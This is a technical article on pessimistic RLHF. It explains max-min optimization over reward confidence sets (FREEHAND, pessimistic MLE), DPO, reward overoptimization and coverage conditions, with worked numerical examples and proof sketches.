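# Max-Min Optimization over Reward Confidence Sets in RLHF and Its Tractable Relaxations

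## Learning a reward from comparisons and the risk of optimizing it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. The usual procedure first fits a reward function to the judgements and then trains the language model to produce responses with high reward. Many reward functions fit the judgements almost equally well, but the usual procedure keeps only one. Pessimistic RLHF keeps all of them and picks the language model whose lowest score among them is highest. The exact form of this method is a max-min problem with clean statistical guarantees, but nobody can solve it directly when the reward functions are neural networks. Researchers solve easier problems instead and give up part of the guarantees. All of these methods assume the same model of preferences.

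### Prompts, responses and preferences

A prompt x is drawn from a distribution ρ, and a language model, called the policy, produces a response y with probability π(y|x). If the whole response is treated as a single action, RLHF is a contextual bandit. The learner sees a context (the prompt), takes one action and earns one reward, and nothing carries over to the next prompt. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) simplifies this further to one prompt with a handful of possible responses, which is a multi-armed bandit.

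In the procedure described in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations produces a first model, which usually also serves as the reference policy π_ref. A model then generates two responses to each prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. N comparisons give the learner N triples (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other.

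The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these choices to a reward r*(x,y) that nobody observes:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. This assumes that such a reward exists, but learning from comparisons doesn't require that assumption. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) cite work on dueling bandits, which defines the best policy as one that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Methods that are pessimistic about rewards still need to assume that a reward exists.

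To estimate r*, the learner minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices,

ℓ(r) = −Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ,yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ,yᵢ⁻)), summed over the N comparisons,

within some reward class, meaning the set of functions under consideration: all linear functions of fixed features, say, or all settings of a neural network. The minimizer r̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE). For language models the reward network is typically the supervised model itself with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Some papers divide ℓ by N, which leaves the MLE unchanged and matters only once a second term joins the loss.

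With a fixed set of responses and a fixed distribution over which pairs annotators compare, r̂ converges to r* as N grows, as long as the compared pairs link all the responses. Zhu and colleagues state this result with one extra condition, that one response has its reward fixed at zero. Without the condition the reward has no unique value. Take any function c(x) of the prompt alone and let r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x). The two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so

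r′(x,y⁺) − r′(x,y⁻) = r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻),

and ℓ(r′) = ℓ(r) on every possible dataset. No number of comparisons can separate rewards of 1 and 0 from rewards of 101 and 100. In ordinary RLHF this shift invariance does no harm, because c(x) does not affect which policy is best. A method that ranks reward functions by the value a policy earns under them has to remove the constant first, usually by subtracting the average reward of a baseline policy.

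### From a reward to a policy

Given a reward, RLHF does not simply look for the response that scores highest. It maximizes the KL-regularized value

J(r,π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))],

where x comes from ρ and y from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away. The weight β > 0 sets the price of moving.

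This problem has a closed-form solution. Define

Z(r,x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) and π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(r,x).

The division by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms in the second definition and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(r,x).

Now put this expression for r into J. The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

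J(r,π) = E[β log Z(r,x)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_r(·|x))].

The first term does not involve π, and the second reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π_r. So π_r is the best policy for r, and its value is J*(r) = β · E[log Z(r,x)]. To get π_r, we multiply the reference policy's probability of each response by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then renormalize. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, so π_r does not change, while J*(r) rises by the average of c(x).

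Z is a sum over every possible response to a prompt, and a language model has far too many responses to enumerate. Practitioners therefore usually approximate π_r with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the policy using responses sampled from it.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round both Z and the separate reward model. The formula above writes the reward in terms of its own best policy. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on reward differences at the same prompt, so when one substitutes the formula into ℓ, the term β log Z(r,x) cancels and leaves a loss on the policy alone:

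ℓ_DPO(π) = −Σᵢ log σ( β log[π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)] − β log[π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)] ).

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each gradient step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with more weight on pairs that the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), currently ranks in the wrong order. The substitution loses no generality because, if π_ref gives every response positive probability, exactly one reward in each set of rewards that differ only by some c(x) has the form β log(π/π_ref).

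DPO makes training much simpler, but it is still maximum likelihood, with the reward written in terms of the policy. The sampling errors that affect r̂ therefore affect the DPO policy too. In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) accordingly count DPO among the offline methods that do not implement pessimism.

### Overoptimization

A reward estimate that is accurate on average can still mislead whoever optimizes it, because optimization concentrates on regions where the error is large and positive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains this from a statistical point of view.

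Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, and responses 1 and 3 once. The thousand comparisons determine the gap between 1 and 2 to within about 0.07. The single comparison favors response 3 with probability 0.27. When it does, the likelihood keeps increasing as the estimated reward of response 3 rises, so the MLE of that reward is infinite.

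Two additions to their example make the policy step visible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 5, so that the unlucky MLE is very nearly (1, 0, 5), and let the reference policy give the three responses probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The closed form for π_r then yields:

| KL weight β | Probability of response 3 | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
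| 4 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 2.63 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 4.92 | 0.02 |

At first the policy shifts weight from response 2 to response 1, and both averages rise. Then the exponential factor outweighs the low reference probability of response 3, and that response takes nearly all the weight. The estimated reward keeps rising throughout. If the single comparison had gone the right way, β = 0.5 would have been a good choice, with an average true reward of 0.88.

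The likelihood shows how uncertain each reward estimate is, but the MLE discards this information. Suppose the thousand comparisons split in the expected proportion. Moving the estimate for response 3 from 5 back to its true value of 0 raises ℓ by only 1.3, while raising response 2 to the level of response 1 would add 111. The data nearly determine the reward for response 2 but barely constrain the reward for response 3, yet r̂ gives a single number for each with no measure of uncertainty.

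Consistency of the MLE does not help here because it requires the comparison distribution to stay fixed as N grows. Zhu and colleagues prove that for every dataset size there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the policy that maximizes the MLE's estimated reward earns one unit less true reward than the best response. In their construction, one pair of responses is compared more rarely as the dataset grows. Language models are plausibly closer to this case than to one with a fixed comparison distribution, because there are always vastly more possible responses than comparisons.

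The same rise and fall appears in real training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, with constants a and b fitted to each setting. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Training the proxies on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

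They found that a larger KL penalty made training settle earlier on the curve, much as stopping early would, without measurably raising gold reward at a given distance. They warn that this may depend heavily on hyperparameters, but it fits the three-response example, where β limits how far the policy moves without affecting which responses it moves towards. DPO and related methods also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

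*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) links how far it is safe to optimize a learned reward to the amount of data. In a stylized model where the rewards of different responses are independent Gaussian draws, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log N, K), where N is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising K well beyond log N therefore adds no gain and risks overoptimization, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 extra units of KL. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this law explained 97 to 99% of the variation. The law gives a sensible overall KL budget, but it doesn't address how to treat two responses when the data support one's reward better than the other's, which pessimism does.

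### Offline and online data

Whether the learner should avoid or seek out responses whose rewards are uncertain depends on whether it will get more labels. In offline RLHF, the set of comparisons is fixed. In online RLHF, the current policy generates new responses during training and annotators compare them, which adds to the dataset.

In offline learning, no new feedback can correct an overestimate before the policy acts on it. Pessimism guards against this by scoring each response at the low end of what the data allow. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two arms whose numerical rewards have means 1 and 0 and noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset holds many pulls of the better arm and one of the worse. Choosing the arm with the higher sample mean loses at least 0.075 in expected reward, however large the dataset. The lower confidence bound algorithm instead subtracts from each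 mean a width √(2 log(4A/δ)/n), where n is the number of pulls of that arm, A the number of arms and δ the tolerated probability of failure. With a thousand pulls against one, and δ = 0.1, it subtracts 0.09 from the better arm and 2.96 from the worse. It then chooses the worse arm only if that arm's single pull gives a reward of about 3.9 or more, which has a probability below one in ten thousand. A good arm with equally little data receives the same large penalty, so offline pessimism can do well only if the data cover a good option well.

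In online learning, unlike the offline case, underrating a response is a bigger problem than overrating it. If the learner overrates a response, the policy produces it, annotators reject it, and the estimate comes down. But the policy may never produce a response the learner underrates, and then it never collects the comparisons that would correct the mistake. An optimistic learner therefore adds the confidence width to its reward estimate instead of subtracting it, which favors uncertain responses until the learner has tried them often enough to judge them. In the bandit setting, this rule is the upper confidence bound algorithm, and its total loss over time is nearly the lowest possible.

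Both rules need a width for every response, and there is no good way to compute one for language models. Cen and colleagues call it extremely difficult to construct confidence intervals for arbitrary neural networks. Widths can fail in small problems too. Zhu and colleagues subtracted them from the MLE in simulations of their bandit example, with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 responses, and the policy still overoptimized. They ran only one random seed, and they suspect the failure came from unbounded rewards, since an estimate that has gone to infinity stays infinite after a finite deduction. The max-min approach replaces the separate widths with a confidence set of whole reward functions, those whose ℓ is within a chosen slack of the best fit.

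## The exact max-min objective and the argument that it works

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) introduced the exact form of pessimistic RLHF in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, with an algorithm they call FREEHAND. They proved the first guarantee for learning from a fixed set of comparisons that holds for general reward classes and requires the data to cover only the policy one wants to match.

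The max-min idea predates FREEHAND. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, considered a learner that knows the reward function but not how its actions change the environment. Their learner keeps every transition model that fits the logged data nearly as well as the best one, then picks the policy whose lowest value across these models is highest. The original bound for this algorithm gets worse as the task gets longer. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) later proved a bound without that dependence. In FREEHAND, the learner instead knows the transitions but is uncertain about the reward. This suits language models, where the state is the text so far and an action appends a token.

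### The confidence set and the objective

FREEHAND starts from the maximum-likelihood estimate r̂ within a reward class 𝒢. It then forms the confidence set

𝓡 = { r ∈ 𝒢 : ℓ(r) ≤ ℓ(r̂) + ζ },

where ℓ is the summed negative log-likelihood and ζ ≥ 0 is the slack. With ζ = 0 only the best-fitting functions remain, and the method reduces to ordinary RLHF. The chosen policy is

π̂ = argmax over π of min over r ∈ 𝓡 of ( J(r,π) − E[r(x,y′)] ), with y′ drawn from a baseline policy π_base.

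Zhan and colleagues omit the KL penalty from J, which corresponds to β = 0. The penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so the argument below works for any β.

The baseline term removes the constant that comparisons cannot determine. Without it, if adding any constant to a reward in 𝒢 gave another reward in 𝒢, the inner minimum would be minus infinity for every policy. Zhan and colleagues recommend defining the baseline with the distribution that produced one of the two responses in each comparison. The learner can then estimate the baseline term from the logged responses, which adds an error that shrinks as 1/√N.

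Earlier work on linear rewards instead used an ellipsoid around r̂ as the confidence set. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sums the squared differences between the reward gaps under r and under r̂, and keeps the functions r for which this sum is small. The likelihood version needs no special structure in 𝒢, and the learner already computes ℓ during training. However, Zhan and colleagues describe the max-min step as computationally hard in general.

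### Why the worst case protects the chosen policy

Let π_tar be a target policy, meaning any policy whose performance one would like to match. Write V(π,r) for J(r,π) minus the baseline's average reward under r, and V_min(π) for the smallest value of V(π,r) over the confidence set. The guarantee rests on two inequalities:

V(π̂,r*) ≥ V_min(π̂) ≥ V_min(π_tar).

The left inequality holds because r* is in the confidence set, so the minimum over the set cannot exceed the value under r*. For r* to be in the set, the reward class must contain it, annotators must choose according to the assumed preference model, and the slack must be large enough. If r* lies outside the set, the worst-case value may no longer be a lower bound on the true value, and the policy can overoptimize just as it can with a single reward estimate.

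The right-hand inequality holds because π̂ maximizes V_min, which requires a solver that finds the exact optimum. If the solver returns a policy whose worst-case value is ε below the best, the final bound grows by ε. A failure in the inner problem is harder to notice. If the solver misses the least favourable reward for π̂, it overstates the worst-case value of π̂, and the bound must also include that error.

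The baseline's true average reward is the same number in V(π_tar,r*) and V(π̂,r*), so it cancels from their difference. Therefore

J(r*,π_tar) − J(r*,π̂) = V(π_tar,r*) − V(π̂,r*) ≤ V(π_tar,r*) − V_min(π_tar).

The right-hand side no longer involves π̂. It measures only how much a reward in the confidence set can underrate the target. Let r₋ be the reward in the set least favourable to the target, and let Δ = r* − r₋. Then the right-hand side equals the average of Δ over the target's responses minus its average over the baseline's.

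The same calculation for a policy that maximizes value under r̂ alone leaves two terms. The first is how much r̂ underestimates the target policy's value, and the second is how much it overestimates the trained policy's value. Bounding the second term requires data on any policy the optimizer might choose. Maximizing the worst-case value over the confidence set removes this term.

### From likelihood to a bound on the gap

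It remains to show that r* is in the set and that the set is narrow. Take a reward class with M functions, and fix one of them, r. The likelihood ratio exp(ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r)) says how many times more probable the observed choices are under r than under r*. If r* generated the choices, this ratio has an average of exactly 1, because in each comparison the true probabilities cancel and leave the probabilities under r, which sum to one. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds M/δ with probability at most δ/M. Adding up over all M functions gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

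ℓ(r*) ≤ ℓ(r) + log(M/δ) for every r in the class, including r̂.

So a slack of log(M/δ) is enough. With a million reward functions and δ = 0.05, this is about 17, regardless of the number of comparisons. The comparisons must be independent because the argument multiplies averages across them.

For infinite classes, M becomes the bracketing number. A bracket is a pair of functions, one lower and one upper, and it contains r if the choice probabilities under r lie between them for every pair of responses. The bracketing number at width 1/N is the smallest number of brackets needed to cover the class when the two functions in each bracket differ by at most 1/N in total. The probabilities that an upper function assigns to the outcomes of a comparison may therefore sum to as much as 1 + 1/N. Over N comparisons, this excess multiplies the average ratio by at most (1 + 1/N)^N, which is less than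 e, so it adds at most 1 to the required slack. For linear rewards with d features, log M grows roughly as d log N.

The width of the set follows from a standard result on maximum likelihood. If r fits the data almost as well as r*, then the choice probabilities under r are close to the true ones on typical pairs from the dataset. The average squared distance between them is at most a constant times (ζ + log(M/δ))/N. To turn closeness in probability into closeness in reward, Zhan and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between 0 and r_max and define

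κ = 1 / (smallest slope of the link function between −r_max and r_max),

where the link function converts a reward gap into a probability of winning. An error of size e in probability then corresponds to an error of at most κ·e in the reward gap. For the Bradley–Terry model κ equals 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max), which is about 5 when r_max = 1 and about 150 when r_max = 5. When one response nearly always wins, the outcomes barely distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 6. Without a bound on rewards κ is infinite and the guarantee says nothing.

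The reward gaps are now accurate on the pairs in the dataset, but the proof needs them to be accurate between the target's responses and the baseline's. The coverage coefficient C measures the cost of this change. For each r in 𝒢, let Δ_r = r* − r. Then

C = largest value over r ∈ 𝒢 of E[Δ_r(y) − Δ_r(y′)] / √( E_data[(Δ_r(y₀) − Δ_r(y₁))²] ), or zero if this is negative.

In the numerator, y comes from the target and y′ from the baseline. In the denominator, y₀ and y₁ are a pair from the dataset. C is large if some function in the class has small errors on the data and large errors on the target's responses.

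Combining these pieces gives the main theorem. With ζ set to a constant times log(M/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(r*,π_tar) − J(r*,π̂) ≤ C · κ · √( c · log(M/δ) / N ),

where c is a universal constant that the theorem does not specify. To come within ε of the target, the learner needs on the order of C²κ²·log(M/δ)/ε² comparisons. Halving the permitted gap takes four times the data. Raising r_max from 1 to 5 multiplies the number by about 870 through κ² alone, if nothing else changes. For linear rewards the bound matches the one for the ellipsoidal set up to logarithmic factors.

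The learner does not need to know π_tar, because the probability-(1 − δ) event concerns only the confidence set and the bound therefore holds for every target policy at once. In particular, the bound compares π̂ with the policy that has the best trade-off between true value and coverage.

The dependence on κ becomes severe in long tasks, where the total reward, and with it r_max, can grow with the number of steps. Zhan and colleagues therefore also analyse comparisons between single actions. In that setting, κ depends on how much worse an action can be than the best one, which can stay small even as the total reward grows. This version doesn't use pessimism. It chooses the action with the highest estimated advantage, and the analysis assumes that actions only slightly worse than the best are rare.

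The analysis also covers the case where the learner doesn't know the transitions. The learner then builds a second confidence set from the logged states, as in Uehara and Sun, and minimizes over both sets together. This adds a term to the bound that is proportional to H·r_max/√N, where H is the number of steps, and that has its own coverage coefficient for the transition models.

### Too little slack and too much

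The earlier three-response example, in which response 3 wins its only comparison by luck, shows how ζ affects the outcome. As before, rewards lie between 0 and 5, and the other thousand comparisons split in the expected proportion. The baseline always gives response 2. The table shows the worst-case value, relative to this baseline, of each of the three policies that always give a single response.

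| Slack ζ | Always response 1 | Always response 2 | Always response 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 5.00 | response 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0 | 1.39 | response 3 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0 | −1.97 | response 1 |
| 120 | −0.04 | 0 | −5.00 | response 2 |

If the slack ζ is too small, the set excludes the reward functions under which response 3's win was luck. The true reward r* enters the set only at ζ ≈ 1.3, but the choice is already correct at about 0.7 because the proof only requires some function in the set to rate the chosen policy no higher than r* does. If ζ is too large, the set contains functions that contradict a thousand comparisons. Above ζ ≈ 111, it includes one that rates response 2 as highly as response 1, and the safest choice is to stay with the baseline. Any ζ between about 0.7 and 111 gives the right answer in this example.

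Too little slack is more dangerous than too much, because it invalidates the lower bound and the theorem then guarantees nothing. Too much slack leaves the lower bound valid but widens the set, and the bound on the gap grows roughly as √ζ. Even with a very large slack, if β = 0, π̂ earns at least as much true reward as the baseline. This follows from taking the baseline itself as the target, which makes the numerator of C zero for every r. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend the data distribution as the baseline, so that the learned policy does no worse than the responses it learned from.

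For large neural networks, the theorem is little help in choosing ζ, so in practice practitioners tune it. A reward model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters can represent at most 2 to the power of 112 billion functions, which means log M could be as large as 78 billion. With 100,000 comparisons and rewards between 0 and 5, ℓ never exceeds about 500,000. A slack of 78 billion would therefore admit the entire reward class, and the comparisons would have no effect on the policy. Many parameter settings give nearly the same function, so the true bracketing number may be far smaller, but nobody has a useful estimate of it for such a model.

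### What the data must cover

In the same example, only one comparison in 1,001 involves response 3. With response 2 as the baseline, the coverage coefficient C is about 1 for a target that always gives response 1 and about 32 for one that always gives response 3. The required sample size grows with C², so competing with the second target would take about a thousand times as much data.

C also depends on the reward class. In a restricted class, errors on unseen responses must resemble errors on seen ones, so C can be moderate even for a target whose responses never occur in the data. If 𝒢 contains every possible function and the baseline is the distribution of the second response in each pair, C rises to √C_tr, where C_tr is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target and its probability as the first response in a pair. C_tr can be very large when a response consists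 of many steps. For example, if the target always takes the right action and that action has probability one half in the data at each of 20 steps, the ratio is 2 at each step but about a million for the whole sequence.

Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner observes a reward at every step, often needs only the per-step ratio to be small. Zhan and colleagues show that this is not enough when people compare whole sequences. In their counterexample, only two steps matter, and actions a and b are available at each. Half the logged sequences are a then b, and the other half are b then a. In one world, a earns 1 at each step and b earns nothing. In the other, b earns 1 and a earns nothing. Every logged sequence has a total reward of 1 in both worlds, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way, and the learner can't tell the worlds apart however much data it has.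 The best policy earns 2, by choosing a twice in the first world or b twice in the second. Any policy the learner chooses earns at least 1 less than this on average in one of the worlds. If the learner observed the reward at each step, a single logged sequence would be enough to identify the world.

The difficulty here comes from the total, since exact numerical scores for the two sequences would be just as uninformative as the comparison. A second lower bound shows that dependence on C_tr is unavoidable without further assumptions. When C_tr is at most K, every learner's worst-case expected loss is at least about √((K − 1)/N) for large N. The upper bound for FREEHAND depends on C_tr and N in nearly the same way, but the lower bound doesn't show that the factors κ and log M are necessary.

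Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that comparisons of whole trajectories suffice under per-step coverage. The loss is of order H²√(C_sa/n) up to constants of the preference model, where C_sa is the largest per-step ratio and n is the number of trajectories. This is consistent with the hard case above because Ren and Xie assume that one Markov policy, which looks only at the current state, generated all the trajectories. In the hard case, the second action is always the opposite of the first although the state never changes, and no Markov policy behaves that way. A Markov policy that takes both actions at both steps would sometimes produce a twice or b twice, and comparisons involving those sequences would identify the world. Ren and Xie also need a class of value functions rich enough to represent the expected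 future reward of every policy under every candidate reward.

Their result helps less for language models than it might seem to. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so every policy is Markov in this sense and the assumption about the data is easy to meet. But the last state and the last token together make up the complete response, so the per-step ratio at the final step is already the ratio for the whole response. Coverage can then be much weaker than C_tr requires only if the reward class links the rewards of different responses, which C takes into account.

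## Linear rewards, where the worst case has a formula

The simplest reward class that links the rewards of different responses is linear, and for linear rewards the minimum over the confidence set has a formula. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied it to comparison data in a method they call pessimistic MLE. The reward is

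r_θ(x,y) = θᵀφ(x,y),

where the feature map φ turns a prompt and a response into d numbers and θ holds one weight for each. The learner knows φ and estimates only θ. For a language model, φ is usually the pre-trained network without its last layer. Theorists still rely on this assumption: *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the same linear reward, and the same kind of confidence set, to relate its own regularizer to pessimism.

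### The ellipsoid around the estimate

Comparison i depends on θ only through the feature difference zᵢ = φ(xᵢ,yᵢ⁺) − φ(xᵢ,yᵢ⁻). The data covariance averages these differences over the dataset:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

For a vector a and a matrix M, write ‖a‖_M = √(aᵀMa). Then ‖θ − θ′‖_S is the root-mean-square disagreement between θ and θ′ about the reward gaps in the logged pairs. If the logged pairs never differ in some feature, an error in that feature's weight adds nothing to this distance. To make the matrix invertible, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity, giving A = S + λI. Their confidence set is

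{ θ : ‖θ − θ̂‖_A ≤ R }, with R = c · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²N) + λB² ),

where θ̂ is the MLE and c is a universal constant. They also require that θ has length at most B and that its weights sum to zero, which helps remove the constant that comparisons cannot determine. If feature vectors have length at most L, rewards lie between −LB and LB, and γ = 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)). This is 1/κ from the previous section with r_max = 2LB. (The paper's lemma has LB in these exponents, but its proof uses 2LB, the largest possible gap.)

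With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ* lies in this set. The proof compares the slope and the curvature of the average loss ℓ/N. Let e = θ̂ − θ*. The loss on comparison i has curvature p(1 − p)(eᵀzᵢ)² in the direction e, where p is the winner's probability and p(1 − p) is at least γ. Curvature therefore raises the average loss by at least ½γ‖e‖²_S between θ* and θ̂. Since θ̂ fits at least as well as θ*, the slope at θ* must lower the loss by at least as much. That slope is an average of N independent terms with mean zero, so its length in the A⁻¹ norm is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/N). Dividing by γ and squaring gives the first term of R². The second term, λB², covers directions with little or no data, where only the bound on θ limits the error.

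The ellipsoid is close to the likelihood-based confidence set of the previous section. Because p(1 − p) lies between γ and 1/4,

(γN/2) · ‖θ − θ̂‖²_S ≤ ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ̂) ≤ (N/8) · ‖θ − θ̂‖²_S,

as long as θ̂ is not at the edge of the permitted range. The likelihood set with slack ζ therefore contains the ellipsoid of radius √(8ζ/N) and fits inside the one of radius √(2ζ/(γN)). If reward gaps are at most 5, these radii differ by a factor of about 6.

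### The worst case as a lower confidence bound

Let m(π) be the policy's mean feature, the average of φ(x,y) over prompts and the policy's responses, and let v be the mean feature of the baseline policy. (Zhu and colleagues allow any fixed vector v.) The policy's value relative to the baseline is θᵀu, where u = m(π) − v. The KL penalty doesn't involve θ, so one can subtract it afterwards.

To minimize θᵀu over the ellipsoid, write θ = θ̂ + e. Then θᵀu = θ̂ᵀu + eᵀu, and only eᵀu varies. Now let w = A^(1/2)e. The constraint ‖e‖_A ≤ R becomes the ordinary ball ‖w‖ ≤ R, and eᵀu becomes wᵀ(A^(−1/2)u). This inner product is smallest when w has length R and points directly away from A^(−1/2)u, and its value there is −R times the length of A^(−1/2)u. That length is ‖u‖_{A⁻¹}, so

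min over θ of θᵀu = θ̂ᵀu − R · ‖u‖_{A⁻¹}.

The minimizer is θ = θ̂ − R · A⁻¹u/‖u‖_{A⁻¹}, so each policy has its own least favourable reward. Substituting it turns the max-min problem into a single maximization of a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated value minus a width. The width is large when u points in a direction along which the logged pairs seldom differ.

The formula leaves out the two extra constraints on θ. When the minimizer violates them, the formula gives a value below the true minimum. This makes the method more conservative than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

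In the earlier three-response example, each response has its own feature, the unlucky MLE is (1, 0, 5), and the baseline always gives response 2. With λ near zero, always giving response 1 scores 1 − 1.0R, and always giving response 3 scores 5 − 31.6R. Response 1 scores highest for R between about 0.13 and 1. The true reward enters the ellipsoid at R ≈ 0.16, so the choice becomes correct at a slightly smaller R than is needed to include the true reward, as it did with the slack ζ.

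The argument of the previous section now gives, for any target policy,

J(r*,π_tar) − J(r*,π̂) ≤ 2R · ‖m(π_tar) − v‖_{A⁻¹}.

The factor 2 appears because θ* and the least favourable θ can lie on opposite sides of θ̂. With λ of order (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²N), the loss shrinks as √((d + log(1/δ))/N)/γ times the norm. This norm corresponds to the coverage coefficient C because, with λ = 0, the largest possible ratio of eᵀu to ‖e‖_S is ‖u‖_{S⁻¹}.

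Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Over problems whose coverage norm (with v = 0) is at most Λ, every learner's worst-case loss is at least a constant times Λ√(d/N), provided d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and N is at least of order dΛ². The problems used in the proof have small rewards, so the bound doesn't show whether the factor 1/γ is necessary.

### A good estimate with a bad policy

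The greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward, can do poorly even though the bound on ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ holds for the MLE itself, without any pessimism. Zhu and colleagues show this with an example that has one prompt and four responses. The true weights are θ* = (−1, 0.1), plus a weight on a third feature that is zero for every response and is included only so that the weights can sum to zero. Of the N comparisons, N − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3.

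The feature difference between responses 1 and 2 is (0, 1), so N − 1 comparisons determine the second weight. The first weight depends on a single comparison between responses 2 and 3. Response 2 is worse by one unit but wins with probability 0.27. When it wins, the likelihood increases with the first weight, so the estimate is the largest value that the length bound B = 2 allows, about 1.36. The table shows the result for N = 10,000, with R = 5/√N = 0.05, v = 0 and the second weight estimated at its true value.

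| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −3.54 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −3.64 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The greedy policy picks response 1 and loses one unit of reward compared with response 4. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the first weight is still estimated from a single comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 however large N is.

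The estimate is still accurate in the theorem's norm. The first weight is off by 2.36, but only one of the N comparisons tests it, so ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_S is about 2.36/√N, or 0.024 here. The greedy policy relies on a direction in which errors barely affect this norm, and the inverse covariance in the lower confidence bound magnifies uncertainty in that direction. Response 4 depends only on the well-tested weight and has a coverage norm close to 1, so pessimistic MLE's loss is at most of order log(1/δ)/√N. Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem with N from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. As N grew, the estimation error shrank and the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero, but the greedy policy stayed poor.

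### One penalty for the average or one for each response

Two different penalties go by the name of pessimistic MLE:

averaged: R · ‖ E[φ(x,y)] − v ‖_{A⁻¹}

per-response: R · E‖ φ(x,y) − v ‖_{A⁻¹}

Both expectations are over prompts and the policy's responses. The 2023 algorithm uses the averaged penalty, which comes from the exact minimization above. In their later *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu and colleagues describe pessimistic MLE as subtracting a width from each response's reward. The two penalties are equal when there is a single prompt and the policy always gives the same response.

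The per-response penalty is at least as large as the averaged penalty, by Jensen's inequality, because a norm is convex. It is equivalent to choosing a separate least favourable θ for each response, whereas the exact problem allows only one θ for all of them. Its advantage is that the problem splits into one small problem per prompt. The learner replaces the estimated reward with r̂(x,y) − R‖φ(x,y) − v‖_{A⁻¹} and runs ordinary RLHF, and with a KL penalty the closed form for the best policy still applies. The averaged penalty doesn't split this way, because changing the response to one prompt changes how much the responses to other prompts add to the penalty.

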